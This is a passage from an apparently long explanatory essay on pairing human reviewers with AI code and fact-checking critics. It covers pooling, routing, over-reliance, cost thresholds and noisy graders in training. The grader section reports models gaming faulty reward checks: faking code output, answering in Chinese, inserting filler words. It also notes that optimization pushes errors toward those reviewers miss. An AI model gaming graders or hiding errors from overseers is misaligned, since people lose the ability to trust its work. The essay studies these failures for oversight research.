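Researchers could separate anchoring from overlap by comparing how often people find the bugs missing from the critic's list when they work with and without that list. In the invented case with easy and hard bugs, a person working alone finds 30% of all bugs but only 15% of those the critic misses. If people with the list also found 15% of the missed bugs, overlap would explain their small contribution. If they found only 5%, the list would have made them search less well. Tufano and colleagues compared recall on all the injected issues together, and McAleese and colleagues compared how comprehensive whole critiques were, so neither comparison can separate the two effects.

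Researchers would also have to record every deletion of a true comment and give everyone the same amount of time. Otherwise a team might match the critic's recall only because the bugs it added offset the true comments it deleted, or beat an unaided person only by working longer.

The critics in both code experiments were based on GPT‑4. A stronger critic would leave fewer bugs to find, and the rest would probably be harder to spot. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) calls for comparisons of people, AI and the two together, to see whether AI support helps reviewers focus on important issues or encourages shallow reviewing.

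A trial proposed in *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) would meet some of these requirements. It would randomly assign scientific reviewers either to receive AI feedback on a paper or to spend the same amount of time reviewing it further without help. Experts would list each paper's major problems, and the researchers would count how many of those problems appeared in each review, along with how many serious but unfounded criticisms. They would also flag harmful changes of opinion that followed an AI suggestion as possible anchoring, but only as descriptive evidence, because the reviewer might have changed their mind without the suggestion.

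## Other ways to combine a person and a critic

Instead of editing the critic's list, a person can review the code separately and pool the two lists, judge only the cases the critic is unsure about, or see the critic's evidence but not its conclusion. Pooling reduces missed problems but leaves the false comments in. Researchers have tested the other two methods mainly on questions with one correct answer, where both can reduce wrong answers.

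### Pooling separate lists

In *Will AI also replace inspectors?*, Campos, Marques and Nakamura (2025) had four experienced inspectors and two AI models, GPT‑4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, look for usability problems in a prototype of a system for assessing children in intensive care. The inspectors and models used the same 16 screenshots, and each inspector worked alone, without AI. The researchers then discarded the false reports and merged the duplicates.

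The inspectors found 72 defects between them and Gemini found 55, but only 20 defects appeared on both lists. The pooled list therefore had 72 + 55 − 20, or 107. All the reviewers together, including GPT‑4o, found 127 defects, and the study measures recall against that total. If r₁ is the inspectors' recall, r₂ is Gemini's, and s is the share of all defects that both found, the pooled recall is

r₁ + r₂ − s = 0.567 + 0.433 − 0.157 = 0.843

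Pooling raises recall more when the lists overlap less, because a defect on both lists counts only once. Gemini found 55 defects, and 35 of them were new to the inspectors, more than the 22 that the fourth inspector added to the findings of the other three. If the inspectors had already found all 55, pooling would have left recall at 0.567. The study reports a smaller gain from GPT‑4o, to 0.724, but that figure seems to leave out defects that GPT‑4o shared with Gemini. The published overlap of 24 defects between GPT‑4o and the inspectors implies a pooled recall of (72 + 52 − 24)/127, or 0.787.

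These recall figures are probably too high, because the 127 defects include only those that somebody found. The overlap between Gemini's finds and the inspectors' gives a rough estimate of how many remain, by the same reasoning as Mills's error seeding. Gemini found 20 of the inspectors' 72 defects, or 28%. If it found 28% of all the defects, its 55 finds imply a total of about 198, and the pooled list's recall was 54%. This estimate assumes that Gemini was as likely to find a defect the inspectors noticed as any other. If people and models tend to notice different kinds of defect, 198 is too high.

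Pooling the inspectors' and Gemini's reports did not improve precision. Before duplicates were merged, 99 of the inspectors' 108 reports were true (0.917), as were 63 of Gemini's 76 (0.829). The combined precision was 162 of 184, or 0.880, which lies between the two because it is their weighted average. Merging duplicates lowers it further, since reviewers repeat one another's true findings more often than their false ones. If none of the false reports coincided, the merged list had 107 true entries and 22 false ones, a precision of 0.83. Some of Gemini's false reports were about things a screenshot cannot show, such as the lack of a loading symbol during a search.

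Somebody therefore still has to check the pooled list. People can do that fairly well, as the CriticGPT teams did when they deleted false comments. If reviewers finish searching before they see the critic's list, it can't anchor their search. This approach requires a full human review, which took these inspectors between 35 and 170 minutes each.

### How much another reviewer adds

Pooling is worthwhile only if the comments that one reviewer alone makes are usually right. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, checked this for 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. They had GPT‑5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro review the original manuscripts. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 separate points from the AI reviews and the journals' published human reviews.

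Twenty-six percent of the AI reviewers' points had no counterpart in any human review. The scientists judged 81.8% of these correct, close to the 84.4% for points that a human reviewer also raised. The AI-only points were somewhat less likely to be highly significant. The best human reviewer of each paper was more accurate, at 92.3%, so adding an AI reviewer to that person would have identified more problems but lowered precision somewhat.

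The scientists' comments suggest why the lists differed. AI reviewers did laborious checks that people tend to skip, such as comparing a paper's equations with its source code. One scientist admitted to not doing this regularly because it takes so long. But AI reviewers also often demanded things that specialists in the field don't expect, or said a paper omitted something it contained. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* found a similar split, with AI reviewers contributing more of the comments on specific claims, experiments and formal mathematics.

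AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped with one another's much more than with people's. Kim and colleagues paired every point in one review with every point in another review of the same paper and estimated the share of pairs that made the same criticism. It was 20.9% for two AI reviewers, 5.1% for an AI and a person, and 3.4% for two people.

These percentages exaggerate the difference because they depend on review length. Two four-point reviews that share three points have 3 matching pairs out of 16, or 19%. Two nine-point reviews that share three points have 3 out of 81, or 4%. The researchers limited AI reviewers to five points per paper, and the AI reviews averaged 4.2 points, while human reviews averaged 8.8. The shorter reviews in this example do still overlap far more, since they share three points of four rather than three of nine.

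Coverage is easier to interpret. A second person raised 26% of the points that any one human reviewer raised, and a single AI reviewer raised 27%, so the AI was about as good a second reader as another person. If three AI reviewers had each raised 27% independently, together they would have raised 1 − 0.73³, or 61%. The actual three raised only 46% because they often raised the same points.

Critics may overlap less in what they find when they review code. In *AACR-Bench* (2026), a code-review benchmark, only 11 of the valid comments were made by three models, and a large share were made by only one. A second model might therefore catch many problems the first one missed.

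But lists can also differ because one of them contains many useless comments. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (Crupi, Tufano and Bavota, 2026) compared 447 comments by human reviewers of open-source projects with 1,290 comments by GPT‑4 Turbo on the same changes. The model raised only 10% of the issues that people had raised. The researchers examined 292 of its other comments and judged about 40% of them meaningful. If that share holds for all 1,189 unmatched comments, pooling the lists would add roughly 480 useful comments and 710 useless ones to the human list. That is about as many useful comments as the people had written, a large gain in recall, though the model was old and saw only one file at a time.

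Crupi and colleagues conclude that AI review can serve as an extra check after a human review but won't save time, because people must still inspect the work themselves and then validate the model's comments.

Critics can also differ from one another and still miss nearly everything that people find. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) tested three AI review products on changes to instruction files for coding agents. Experts had confirmed 1,912 concerns that human reviewers had raised about these files. Only 3 of these concerns appeared in all three products' reviews, and the pooled reviews covered 132, or 6.9%. Many of the human concerns were about whether a rule should exist, which depends on what a project's developers want. A person's separate review would find many problems of this kind that a larger pool of critics would still miss.

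### Sending uncertain cases to a person

Having people review everything takes a lot of effort. Routing saves most of that effort by letting the AI decide the cases where it is confident and sending the rest to people. The Google DeepMind study *Human-AI Complementarity* tested this on fact-checking. Raters judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers in real conversations. The correct answer for each sentence was the majority verdict of three specially trained raters.

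The AI fact-checker split a sentence into its claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence and discarded runs with formatting errors. They took the most common verdict in the remaining runs as the AI's answer, and the share of those runs with that verdict as its confidence. For example, if the most common verdict was "accurate" and it came up in 31 of 50 valid runs, the confidence was 0.62.

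The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. People recruited online were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Using the human majority's verdicts for those 280 sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

If people receive a share q of the cases, and on those cases are right with frequency h while the AI is right with frequency a, routing improves accuracy by

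q(h − a) = (280/1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

People who are worse than the AI overall can still improve the result if they are better on the cases they receive. The 1.6-point gain amounts to about 30 more correct verdicts, and to achieve it people reviewed 15% of the sentences.

Routing can't correct errors that the AI makes confidently. The AI was wrong about roughly 236 sentences, and about 111 of those were among the 280 routed to people. The other 125 errors would have remained even if people had judged every routed sentence perfectly. The researchers also chose the cutoff of 0.62 on the same sentences they used to measure the improvement, so the improvement might be smaller on new sentences.

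Rishub Jain, a lead author of the DeepMind study, also led two broader tests, and routing helped much less in both. The first, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), used questions on subjects including science, long documents and detecting deception. GPT‑5 mini answered 68.9% correctly by itself, and routing raised this to 69.3%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in this study.

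The formula explains the disappointing result. The questions where GPT‑5 mini was least confident were hard for people too. It answered 37.7% of them correctly, while people working without help answered only 28.4% correctly. On 8.9% of all questions, people were right and the model was wrong, but its confidence didn't identify those questions. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

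The later test, in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), had more room for improvement. People and models scored about the same on its 3,957 questions related to the oversight of AI, with 62.5% for the majority of three raters and 65.3% for Anthropic's Sonnet. Errors were also less correlated between a person and a model (0.41) than between Sonnet and Gemini (0.60), which fits the finding that AI reviewers of scientific papers resemble one another. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so a router that always chose correctly between them would have scored 78.0%.

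Real routers captured almost none of this. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of human rating. Even with only the best routing rule counted for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the better source alone. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right answer in 73% of random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, compared with 50% by chance. Its confidence was therefore somewhat informative, but evidently not enough to decide when to overrule Sonnet.

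The fact-checking result therefore seems to depend on a good measure of the AI's confidence and on people who can do better than the AI when that confidence is low. The DeepMind raters could search the web to check whether a single sentence was true. A router that sends people obscure scientific questions they can't answer only replaces the AI's guesses with theirs.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

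The AI can still help people assess the 280 uncertain sentences passed to them. In a further experiment, *Human-AI Complementarity* compared ten groups of raters, averaging 72 people each. One group worked without the AI's output, and the others saw different parts of it: its search results, the quotations it selected as evidence, its reasoning, its verdict or its confidence.

The danger is over-reliance, where people who see the AI's output do worse on the cases it gets wrong than they would have alone. The table shows how often individual raters were right when the AI's verdict was right and when it was wrong.

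| What raters saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is calculated here from the other two figures in its row.)

Search results and quotations helped raters when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did even better when it was right but much worse when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. If the AI finds the right source but misreads it, a rater who sees only the source can still read it correctly.

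The order of the table's rows depends on how often the AI is right. With these figures, raters who saw everything would do better than those who saw only evidence if the AI were right more than about 74% of the time, but it was right on about 60% of the uncertain sentences. The best display therefore depends on routing, which sends people the cases where the AI's verdict is least trustworthy.

Two less persuasive displays made no clear difference. One showed search results without selected quotations, and the other showed a debate with one case for each verdict. Raters may have ignored them, and the debate display had roughly twice as much text as any other. Offering a bonus for accurate ratings didn't fix over-reliance, and all the displays made raters slower.

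The researchers then collected more ratings from people who saw search results and quotations, and again took majority votes. The votes were right on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences, which raised overall accuracy with routing from 89.3% to 91.3%. But this round was open to everyone who had taken part before, so some raters had already practised, and the two-point improvement can't be attributed to the evidence alone.

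A later round suggests that practice accounted for much of it. By then, unaided raters' accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Routing to these practised raters was about as accurate without help (90.3%) as with evidence (90.5%). Because they had become good at the task, following the AI was more likely to make them less accurate. The fullest display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered their individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

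Both follow-up studies showed people possible answers and found the same weakness. For the questions on which GPT‑5 mini was least confident, Xu and colleagues gave raters its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model's preferred answer was right, but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, an increase that was not statistically significant.

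Shi and colleagues tried to keep raters from deferring to the model by showing them three answers in random order and hiding the model's confidence. Raters still seldom corrected the model's wrong answers. On the questions Sonnet got wrong by itself, the raters' majority answer was right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with it. In one lie-detection dataset, when the model's favourite answer was wrong but another of the three was right, only 11% of raters who chose one of the three chose the right one. Each answer came with an argument in its favour, so raters were still reading the model's conclusions.

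The study's other form of help divided a question into smaller ones and left the uncertain parts to the rater. On a set of questions about different cultures, the model filled in 96% of the parts in advance, so raters mostly reviewed its answers instead of thinking for themselves, much as CriticGPT's human partners reviewed a list it had already written. On questions that Gemini got wrong by itself, the majority's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The researchers did not randomly assign raters to the forms of help, so differences between the groups may explain part of these declines.

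### What carries over to code review

Accuracy on yes-or-no questions is different from recall over an open list of bugs. Suppose 5 of 100 functions contain a bug. A reviewer who approves all 100 is right 95% of the time but finds none of the bugs. Accuracy can also improve entirely through fewer false alarms, which would raise precision without catching more bugs.

In one of the datasets used by Shi and colleagues, raters judged whether detailed plans by AI agents were safe. With help, they raised fewer false alarms about safe plans but missed more of the unsafe ones. They recognized 89.7% of the unsafe plans without help, 84.9% when the question was divided into parts, and 81.2% when they were given three suggested answers. The help was therefore counterproductive if the purpose is to catch unsafe plans.

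A fact-checker's rater also knows which sentence to judge. A code reviewer has such a specific question only when checking whether a comment describes a real bug. The findings about evidence therefore apply most directly to deleting false comments and keeping true ones. In the "/safedir" example, a critic could show that the function opens "/safedir-old/passwords" and leave the reviewer to decide whether it should. For the complaint that the encryption library's name is wrong, it could show that the program imports the library without an error. Either result would be more useful than a confidently worded paragraph, and the reviewer could reproduce it.

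Evidence might also help with bugs that no comment mentions. A tool could run each function on unusual inputs and show the results without saying which ones are wrong. Someone reviewing the function that averages a student's marks would see it crash for a student with no marks. But the tool's choice of inputs would still direct the reviewer's attention. The fact-checking experiments also did not measure whether evidence helps people find problems that nobody has pointed out.

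Routing has a similar limitation. A team could save time and remove some false comments by sending a critic's least certain comments to a person and accepting the rest. But this can't recover a bug the critic missed, because there is no comment about it to send. To raise recall, the team would have to send the person the pieces of code in which the critic is most likely to have missed something.

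The complexity of a change could guide how much review it gets. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* found that AI review agents catch fewer bugs in large changes that mix different kinds of work, and fewer bugs that require reasoning about distant parts of the code. The agents also did much worse on the company codebases than on the open-source projects, partly because more of the bugs in the company code could be confirmed only with knowledge of the wider project. The researchers recommend putting more effort, both human and automated, into reviewing complex changes.

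Whether that helps depends on the same comparison as in fact-checking. Suppose simple and complex changes contain 100 bugs each, and the critic finds 80 in the simple changes and 50 in the complex ones. A person who finds 30% of the bugs the critic missed would add 6 by reviewing the simple changes and 15 by reviewing the complex ones. But if the complex changes take three times as long to read, the person finds slightly fewer bugs per hour in them. People may well also find less than 30% of the missed bugs in code that is hard for everyone. The benchmark measured only the agents, so it doesn't show whether people would find more bugs per hour in complex changes.

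Pooling needs the least adaptation, since the usability and peer-review studies already used open lists of problems. The reviewer would search the code first, write down what they found, and only then open the critic's list to remove its false comments. If the two searches were independent, pooling would raise recall in the earlier example from the critic's 60% to 72%. A fair test against editing would have to give both arrangements the same total time, because pooling requires the reviewer to search the code as well as check the critic's list.

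## Which error costs more: rating for training and reviewing code in use

Accepting more false comments to catch one more bug may or may not be worthwhile, depending on how much harm each error does. A developer who reads a false comment on a code change loses some time and some trust in the tool. If a contractor rating answers for training believes a false comment, the rating may teach the next model to avoid good code.

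### When a comment is worth showing

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, includes a reviewer that checks every code change the company's engineers propose. Trębacz and colleagues give the rule behind it, in which the expected value of showing a comment is

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Catching a bug prevents the harm it would have done, but the developer has to check whether each comment is right. A false alarm does further harm when, for instance, the developer "fixes" sound code.

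Let p be the probability that the comment is correct, S the cost saved, C the cost of checking and F the cost of a false alarm. The comment is worth showing if pS − C − (1 − p)F is greater than zero, which means that

p > (C + F) / (S + F)

The table gives this threshold for some invented amounts of lost developer time, in minutes. A false alarm wastes 10 minutes on top of the checking time.

| Time to check the comment | Bug worth 10 minutes | Bug worth 20 minutes | Bug worth 100 minutes |
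|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| 5 minutes | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 60 minutes | Never worth showing | Never worth showing | 0.64 |

If checking a warning takes 5 minutes, a warning about a bug that would waste 100 minutes is worth showing even if such warnings are wrong six times out of seven. A warning about a bug that would waste 10 minutes has to be right three times out of four. If the bug would waste no more time than the check takes, the warning is never worth showing, even when it is certainly true. The rule therefore excludes many nitpicks, such as Trębacz and colleagues' example of a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook.

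A single confidence cutoff for all comments would therefore work badly, because it would either hide doubtful warnings about serious bugs or show doubtful remarks about minor ones. The critic has to estimate both how serious a bug is and how likely its comment is to be right.

Checking can take far longer than 5 minutes. In a talk about the reviewer, Trębacz recalled thinking a comment was wrong and finding out only after an hour's work that it was right. The table's first row shows the benefit of making comments easier to check, for example by attaching a failing test.

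### Why OpenAI accepted lower recall

The rule values each comment separately, but false comments also affect how developers treat the next ones. Trębacz and colleagues accepted "modestly reduced recall" in the deployed reviewer because developers bypass tools that are slow or noisy. A noisy reviewer might find 60 of 100 bugs, but if developers read only half its comments, they learn about 30. A quieter one that finds 40 bugs, and whose comments they read 90% of the time, tells them about 36. (These figures are invented, and OpenAI has not published such a comparison.)

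The rule also gives silence a value of zero, but silence can do harm because developers may take a lack of comments as proof that the code is safe.

Users can change the balance between precision and recall with written instructions. In OpenAI's tests, these ranged from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to reporting as many findings as possible. A team can also put its own guidelines in an AGENTS.md file, for example to make the reviewer stricter with a payment system than with a prototype.

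Many earlier AI reviewers saw only the changed lines and perhaps a little of the code around them. When OpenAI gave GPT‑5 access to the whole repository and let it run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. For example, another file may show whether a function ever receives an empty list, and so whether a complaint about empty lists is a false alarm or a real bug.

Training the model specifically for review helped further. OpenAI had experienced software engineers judge comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. GPT‑5, given only the changed lines, made many high-impact comments but also many false ones, while the specially trained GPT‑5‑Codex made fewer incorrect or unimportant comments. According to Trębacz, even these engineers found it hard to judge comments on code they didn't maintain, which is one reason OpenAI also looks at what code authors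 do with the comments they receive.

### What a changed line can show

Within OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes that Codex's cloud version wrote entirely by itself. 46% of those comments led to a further change, compared with 53% of comments on human-written code.

These figures don't measure precision directly, so the reviewer's true precision could be higher or lower than 52.7%. An author may follow a wrong comment because the edit is harmless and takes less time than working out whether the comment is right. Authors often have Codex make the edit, which makes it even easier to comply without thinking. They may also rewrite the line for some other reason. But an author may also agree with a comment and postpone the fix, or dismiss a correct comment, as Trębacz nearly did.

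If precision were 52.7%, checking a comment took 5 minutes, and a false alarm wasted another 10, the average comment would be worth showing when missing the bug would waste more than about 18 minutes. Even then, many individual comments could fall below their own thresholds.

In *The Verification Stack*, Wang and Smith (2026) use similar evidence to evaluate a review tool from OpenHands, a developer of coding agents. They define precision as the share of the tool's suggestions that end up in the merged code, as judged by a language model. A code change that gets no suggestions from the tool counts as perfect precision, so the tool can raise its score by making none. They define recall as the tool's share of all adopted suggestions. Bugs that nobody noticed don't lower this figure, and the tool has an advantage because it runs before 85% of human reviews.

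### How developers answered CodeRabbit

Developers' replies can show why they rejected a review comment. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, studied replies to CodeRabbit, a popular AI review tool, in 239 open-source projects between September 2023 and September 2025. They classified 297 replies by hand and had GPT‑5.1 classify the other 30,776, after checking that it agreed well with their labels.

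| Developer's response | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Accepted the comment | 36.4% |
| Discussed it with colleagues | 7.3% |
| Rejected it: the problem did not exist | 24.4% |
| Rejected it: the code was a deliberate compromise | 13.3% |
| Rejected it: the developer preferred another style | 10.3% |
| Rejected it: outside the purpose of the change | 5.7% |
| Rejected it: already dealt with | 2.6% |

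(The shares for the reasons are calculated here from the published counts.)

About a quarter of these comments described problems that did not exist. Another quarter or so were valid but unwanted. For example, one developer declined to add error handling because the code was still a prototype. Such a comment may be correct but not worth the developer's time, and only someone who knows the project's plans can tell whether it is.

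Acceptance of CodeRabbit's comments can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 52.7%, because developers replied to only 31,073 of its 332,693 comments. The data doesn't show whether the other developers fixed the bug or ignored the comment, so the true acceptance rate could be anywhere from 3% to 94%. The classification also leaned towards rejection, because GPT‑5.1 had to label a reply as a rejection unless the developer expressed agreement or an intention to act, or called in another person. A developer who only asked CodeRabbit a question could therefore count as rejecting its comment.

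Access to the repository, which CodeRabbit already has, doesn't seem to be enough to prevent false alarms. CodeRabbit had misread the code under review in 43.4% of false alarms and misunderstood the system's design or behaviour in another 43.0%. Only 10.3% came from not seeing how other files worked.

Lin and colleagues also trained small models to predict which comments developers would reject, so that a tool could hide them. The best one flagged 87% of the rejected comments in the test, and 68% of its flags were right. If 1,000 comments had the same rejection rate as the full dataset, the tool would leave about 280 visible. The share that developers accept or discuss would rise from 44% to 74%, but the tool would also hide about 230 of the 437 comments that they would have accepted or discussed.

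A comment flagged by such a filter still has a 32% chance of being welcome. If it also has a 32% chance of being correct, and checking it takes 5 minutes, then under the cost rule the filter should hide comments about bugs worth 10 or 20 minutes but show those about bugs worth 100 minutes.

### Why OpenAI wants more false alarms during training

When a model grades code during training, OpenAI prefers it to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if it raises more false alarms. No developer has to read its objections, so almost no time is spent checking them. In the example, that lowers the threshold from 0.75 to 0.5 when catching a bug is worth 10 minutes, and from 0.14 to 0.09 when it is worth 100. The grader can also use extra information about the task, while a deployed reviewer often has to guess the developer's intent.

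But false alarms do harm in training too. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model trained too heavily to score well with its grader may learn to write overly cautious or stylized code. OpenAI therefore trains its deployed reviewer separately instead of reusing the grader.

OpenAI's argument is about automatic graders. Like developers, human raters have to spend time on each comment, but their ratings are used in training, as a grader's scores are.

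### How each error distorts a rating

Suppose a rater compares two versions of the function that drops a student's lowest mark and averages the rest. Version A divides by the wrong number, and version B is correct.

| What the rater believes about A | What the rater believes about B | Likely preference |
|---|---|---|
| It has a bug | It is sound | B, correctly |
| It is sound (missed bug) | It is sound | Either one, depending on style |
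| It has a bug | It has a bug (hallucinated) | Either one, depending on which bug looks worse |
| It is sound (missed bug) | It has a bug (hallucinated) | A, wrongly |

In this comparison, the two errors are equally harmful. If a rater can't check the critic's complaints, the chance of choosing the working solution is, by the earlier formula, 1/2 + (a − b)/2, where a is the chance of a serious complaint about the buggy version and b is the chance of one about the sound version. If the critic misses ten more bugs in a hundred, a falls by 0.1. If it hallucinates serious bugs in ten more sound programs in a hundred, b rises by 0.1. Either change lowers the chance of a correct choice by 5 percentage points.

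Editing a critic's list could therefore improve training data even if the editor adds no new bugs to it. If a is 0.7 and b is 0.4, the rater chooses correctly 65% of the time. If someone first deletes half of the serious false complaints, b falls to 0.2 and the figure rises to 75%. Deleting nitpicks would help less, since raters seldom choose between programs because of a nitpick.

The two errors differ more when both programs are sound or both are buggy. If the critic hallucinates a bug in one of two sound programs, the rater chooses the other, which is also sound. But if both programs have bugs and the critic finds only the milder one, the rater will probably prefer the program with the worse bug.

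An error that affects both programs equally doesn't change the preference. If the critic makes the same false complaint about each, the complaints cancel out. If both contain the same missed bug, the preference may still be right about everything else, but the reward model learns nothing about that bug.

For the same reason, harsher ratings are not necessarily better. In Saunders and colleagues' summary experiment, raters with a critic's help found fault with 78% of the model's answers, compared with 54% without help, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9. If every rating had fallen by the same amount, no preference would have changed. Help improves a comparison only when it lowers the worse answer's rating more than the better answer's.

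### Why consistent errors do more harm

More ratings can correct random errors but not consistent ones. If five raters each have an independent 70% chance of choosing the better program, their majority is right 84% of the time. If a shared misconception lowers each rater's chance to 30%, the majority is right 16% of the time. A reward model trained on such ratings learns the misconception, and more such ratings strengthen the error. A post from the UK's AI Security Institute, *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, makes a similar distinction between random human error, which a system can overcome by sampling enough answers, and systematic error, which it can get around only by asking different questions.

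Experiments with automatic graders show what both kinds of error do to a trained model. They use reinforcement learning in which a program or another model marks each answer right or wrong, instead of human preferences. (This literature calls a wrong answer that the grader accepts a "false positive". That corresponds to a missed bug, not a hallucinated one.)

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses random errors with the quantity

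J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

J is the same as a − b in the formula for a rater's choice. When J is positive, the model still learns, but more slowly. When J is zero, it learns nothing, and when J is negative, wrong answers come to dominate its output. In experiments on programming tasks with artificial noise, the boundary was at zero, as predicted.

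Even when errors are random, wrongful acceptances do slightly more harm than wrongful rejections. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that at a J of 0.3, the study's model scored 16.0 when most of the errors were wrongful rejections and 14.6 when most were wrongful acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors. This small gap gives some support to OpenAI's preference for strict graders.

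Models differ greatly in how much noise they tolerate. In another study in the survey, Qwen2.5‑7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, close to the 75.9% it reached with correct rewards. Llama‑3.1‑8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

Consistent errors can do much more damage. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) used deliberately faulty graders to train small models to add and subtract decimals.

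| Grader's fault | Effect on the model |
|---|---|
| Makes moderate random errors | Learns more slowly, with similar final accuracy |
| Rejects every answer in English | Learns much more slowly at first, then recovers |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Loses nearly all its accuracy |

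Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 64.3% with the "Certainly" fault, 0.6% with the "python" fault, and 85.6% with a faultless grader. A model can begin an answer with "Certainly" and still do the arithmetic correctly, but once every answer earns the reward, the reward no longer favors correct answers. The "python" fault led the model to write code and make up the code's output instead of doing the arithmetic it had been able to do.

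The damage from a grader's errors depended on whether the model could learn to trigger them and whether doing so interfered with the real task. The grader's initial error rate did not predict the damage. When Egashira and colleagues limited the wrong answers one grader accepted to those on one side of the right answer, the grader made fewer errors at the start, but the models trained with it ended up worse.

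Training can likewise reinforce a bug that raters regularly miss if the bug comes with something they reward, such as code that passes the simple tests in the study by Wen and colleagues. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimization generally concentrates a model's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

Consistent false complaints did less harm in the arithmetic experiment, but they still changed the models' behaviour. One model answered in Chinese, which got it past the grader that rejected English. The other inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both recovered much of their accuracy, but few users would want such answers.

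In code, a consistent hallucination could create real bugs. Suppose a critic habitually calls a check for an empty list redundant, and raters believe it. They will prefer programs without the check, so training will make it rarer. In the formula from Shapira and colleagues, if 80% of programs have the check and the complaint lowers the average multiplier for those programs to 0.7, against 1 for the rest, the share with the check falls to about 74%. More programs would then crash when a student has no marks.

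A shared critic makes this kind of error more likely. A hundred contractors working alone will make many different mistakes, but if they all read the same critic's complaints, they may all repeat its mistakes. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that critics may remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones that make RLHF less effective. Having people edit the critiques helps only if they recognize the critic's recurring errors. If every contractor deletes some false complaints at random but believes the same plausible one, that complaint causes most of the harm.

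### The training experiment that is still missing

McAleese and colleagues did not determine which balance between missed and hallucinated bugs is best for training, because of the cost. They never trained a code-writing model on ratings made with CriticGPT's help, but assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model.

Later studies come close to this experiment, but none described here compares models trained on human ratings made with and without a critic. The closest is *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), in which annotators could use search engines and language models when choosing the better of two responses. To judge code, they had a language model run it but made the final decision themselves. The researchers found that this protocol helped produce better reward models, but it combined several kinds of assistance and did not vary how many false or missing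 complaints the annotators saw.

*RLTHF* (2025) trained models on labels that people and AI had produced together, though the people did not work from critiques. GPT‑4o labelled the comparisons, and people relabelled a targeted 6–7% of them. A reward model trained on the result then labelled the whole dataset. On a set of assistant conversations, models trained on GPT‑4o's labels had a win rate of 49.2%, compared with 55.7% for those trained on human labels. Models trained with targeted correction did better than both, and better than models trained with the same amount of human work on randomly chosen comparisons. This suggests that a little human labelling can improve training if it goes to well-chosen cases.

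Other researchers use critiques in training without showing them to raters. *EnGRICH* (2026) trains reward models on 60,000 comparisons, 12,000 of which include critiques derived from human ones. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) trains a strong model on critiques by a weaker one. It keeps a critique only if the strong model reaches a correct answer after reading it and the critique passes a separate check for relevance and usefulness. This removes many misleading critiques, but it requires a way to tell which answers are correct, and human ratings matter most where no such test exists.

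A smaller version of the missing experiment could compare just two balances of precision and recall. One group of raters would see a critic's long, unedited lists, and another would see the same lists with the false comments removed. Researchers would train a model on each group's ratings and count the bugs in the code each model wrote. Counting the rating errors would not be enough, because the same number of errors can have a very different effect if one group's errors all favour the same kind of bug.

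## What the person adds as critics improve

A reviewer who edits an AI critic's list of comments helps most when many of the comments are false. As the critic improves, the reviewer has fewer false comments to remove and more true ones that they might remove by mistake, so a reviewer whose skill stays the same can start to do more harm than good.

### Editing a better list

Take a reviewer who keeps five in six true comments and one in three false ones, as in the editing model, but who adds nothing. The program has 10 bugs. One critic writes 6 true comments and 6 false ones, and a stronger critic writes 9 true and 1 false. (Fractions are averages over many such programs.)

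| List | True comments | False comments | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker critic | 6 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Weaker critic, edited | 5 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Stronger critic | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Stronger critic, edited | 7.5 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.75 |

With the weaker critic, the reviewer removes four false comments for every true one lost, but with the stronger critic, the reviewer loses more than two true comments for every false one removed.

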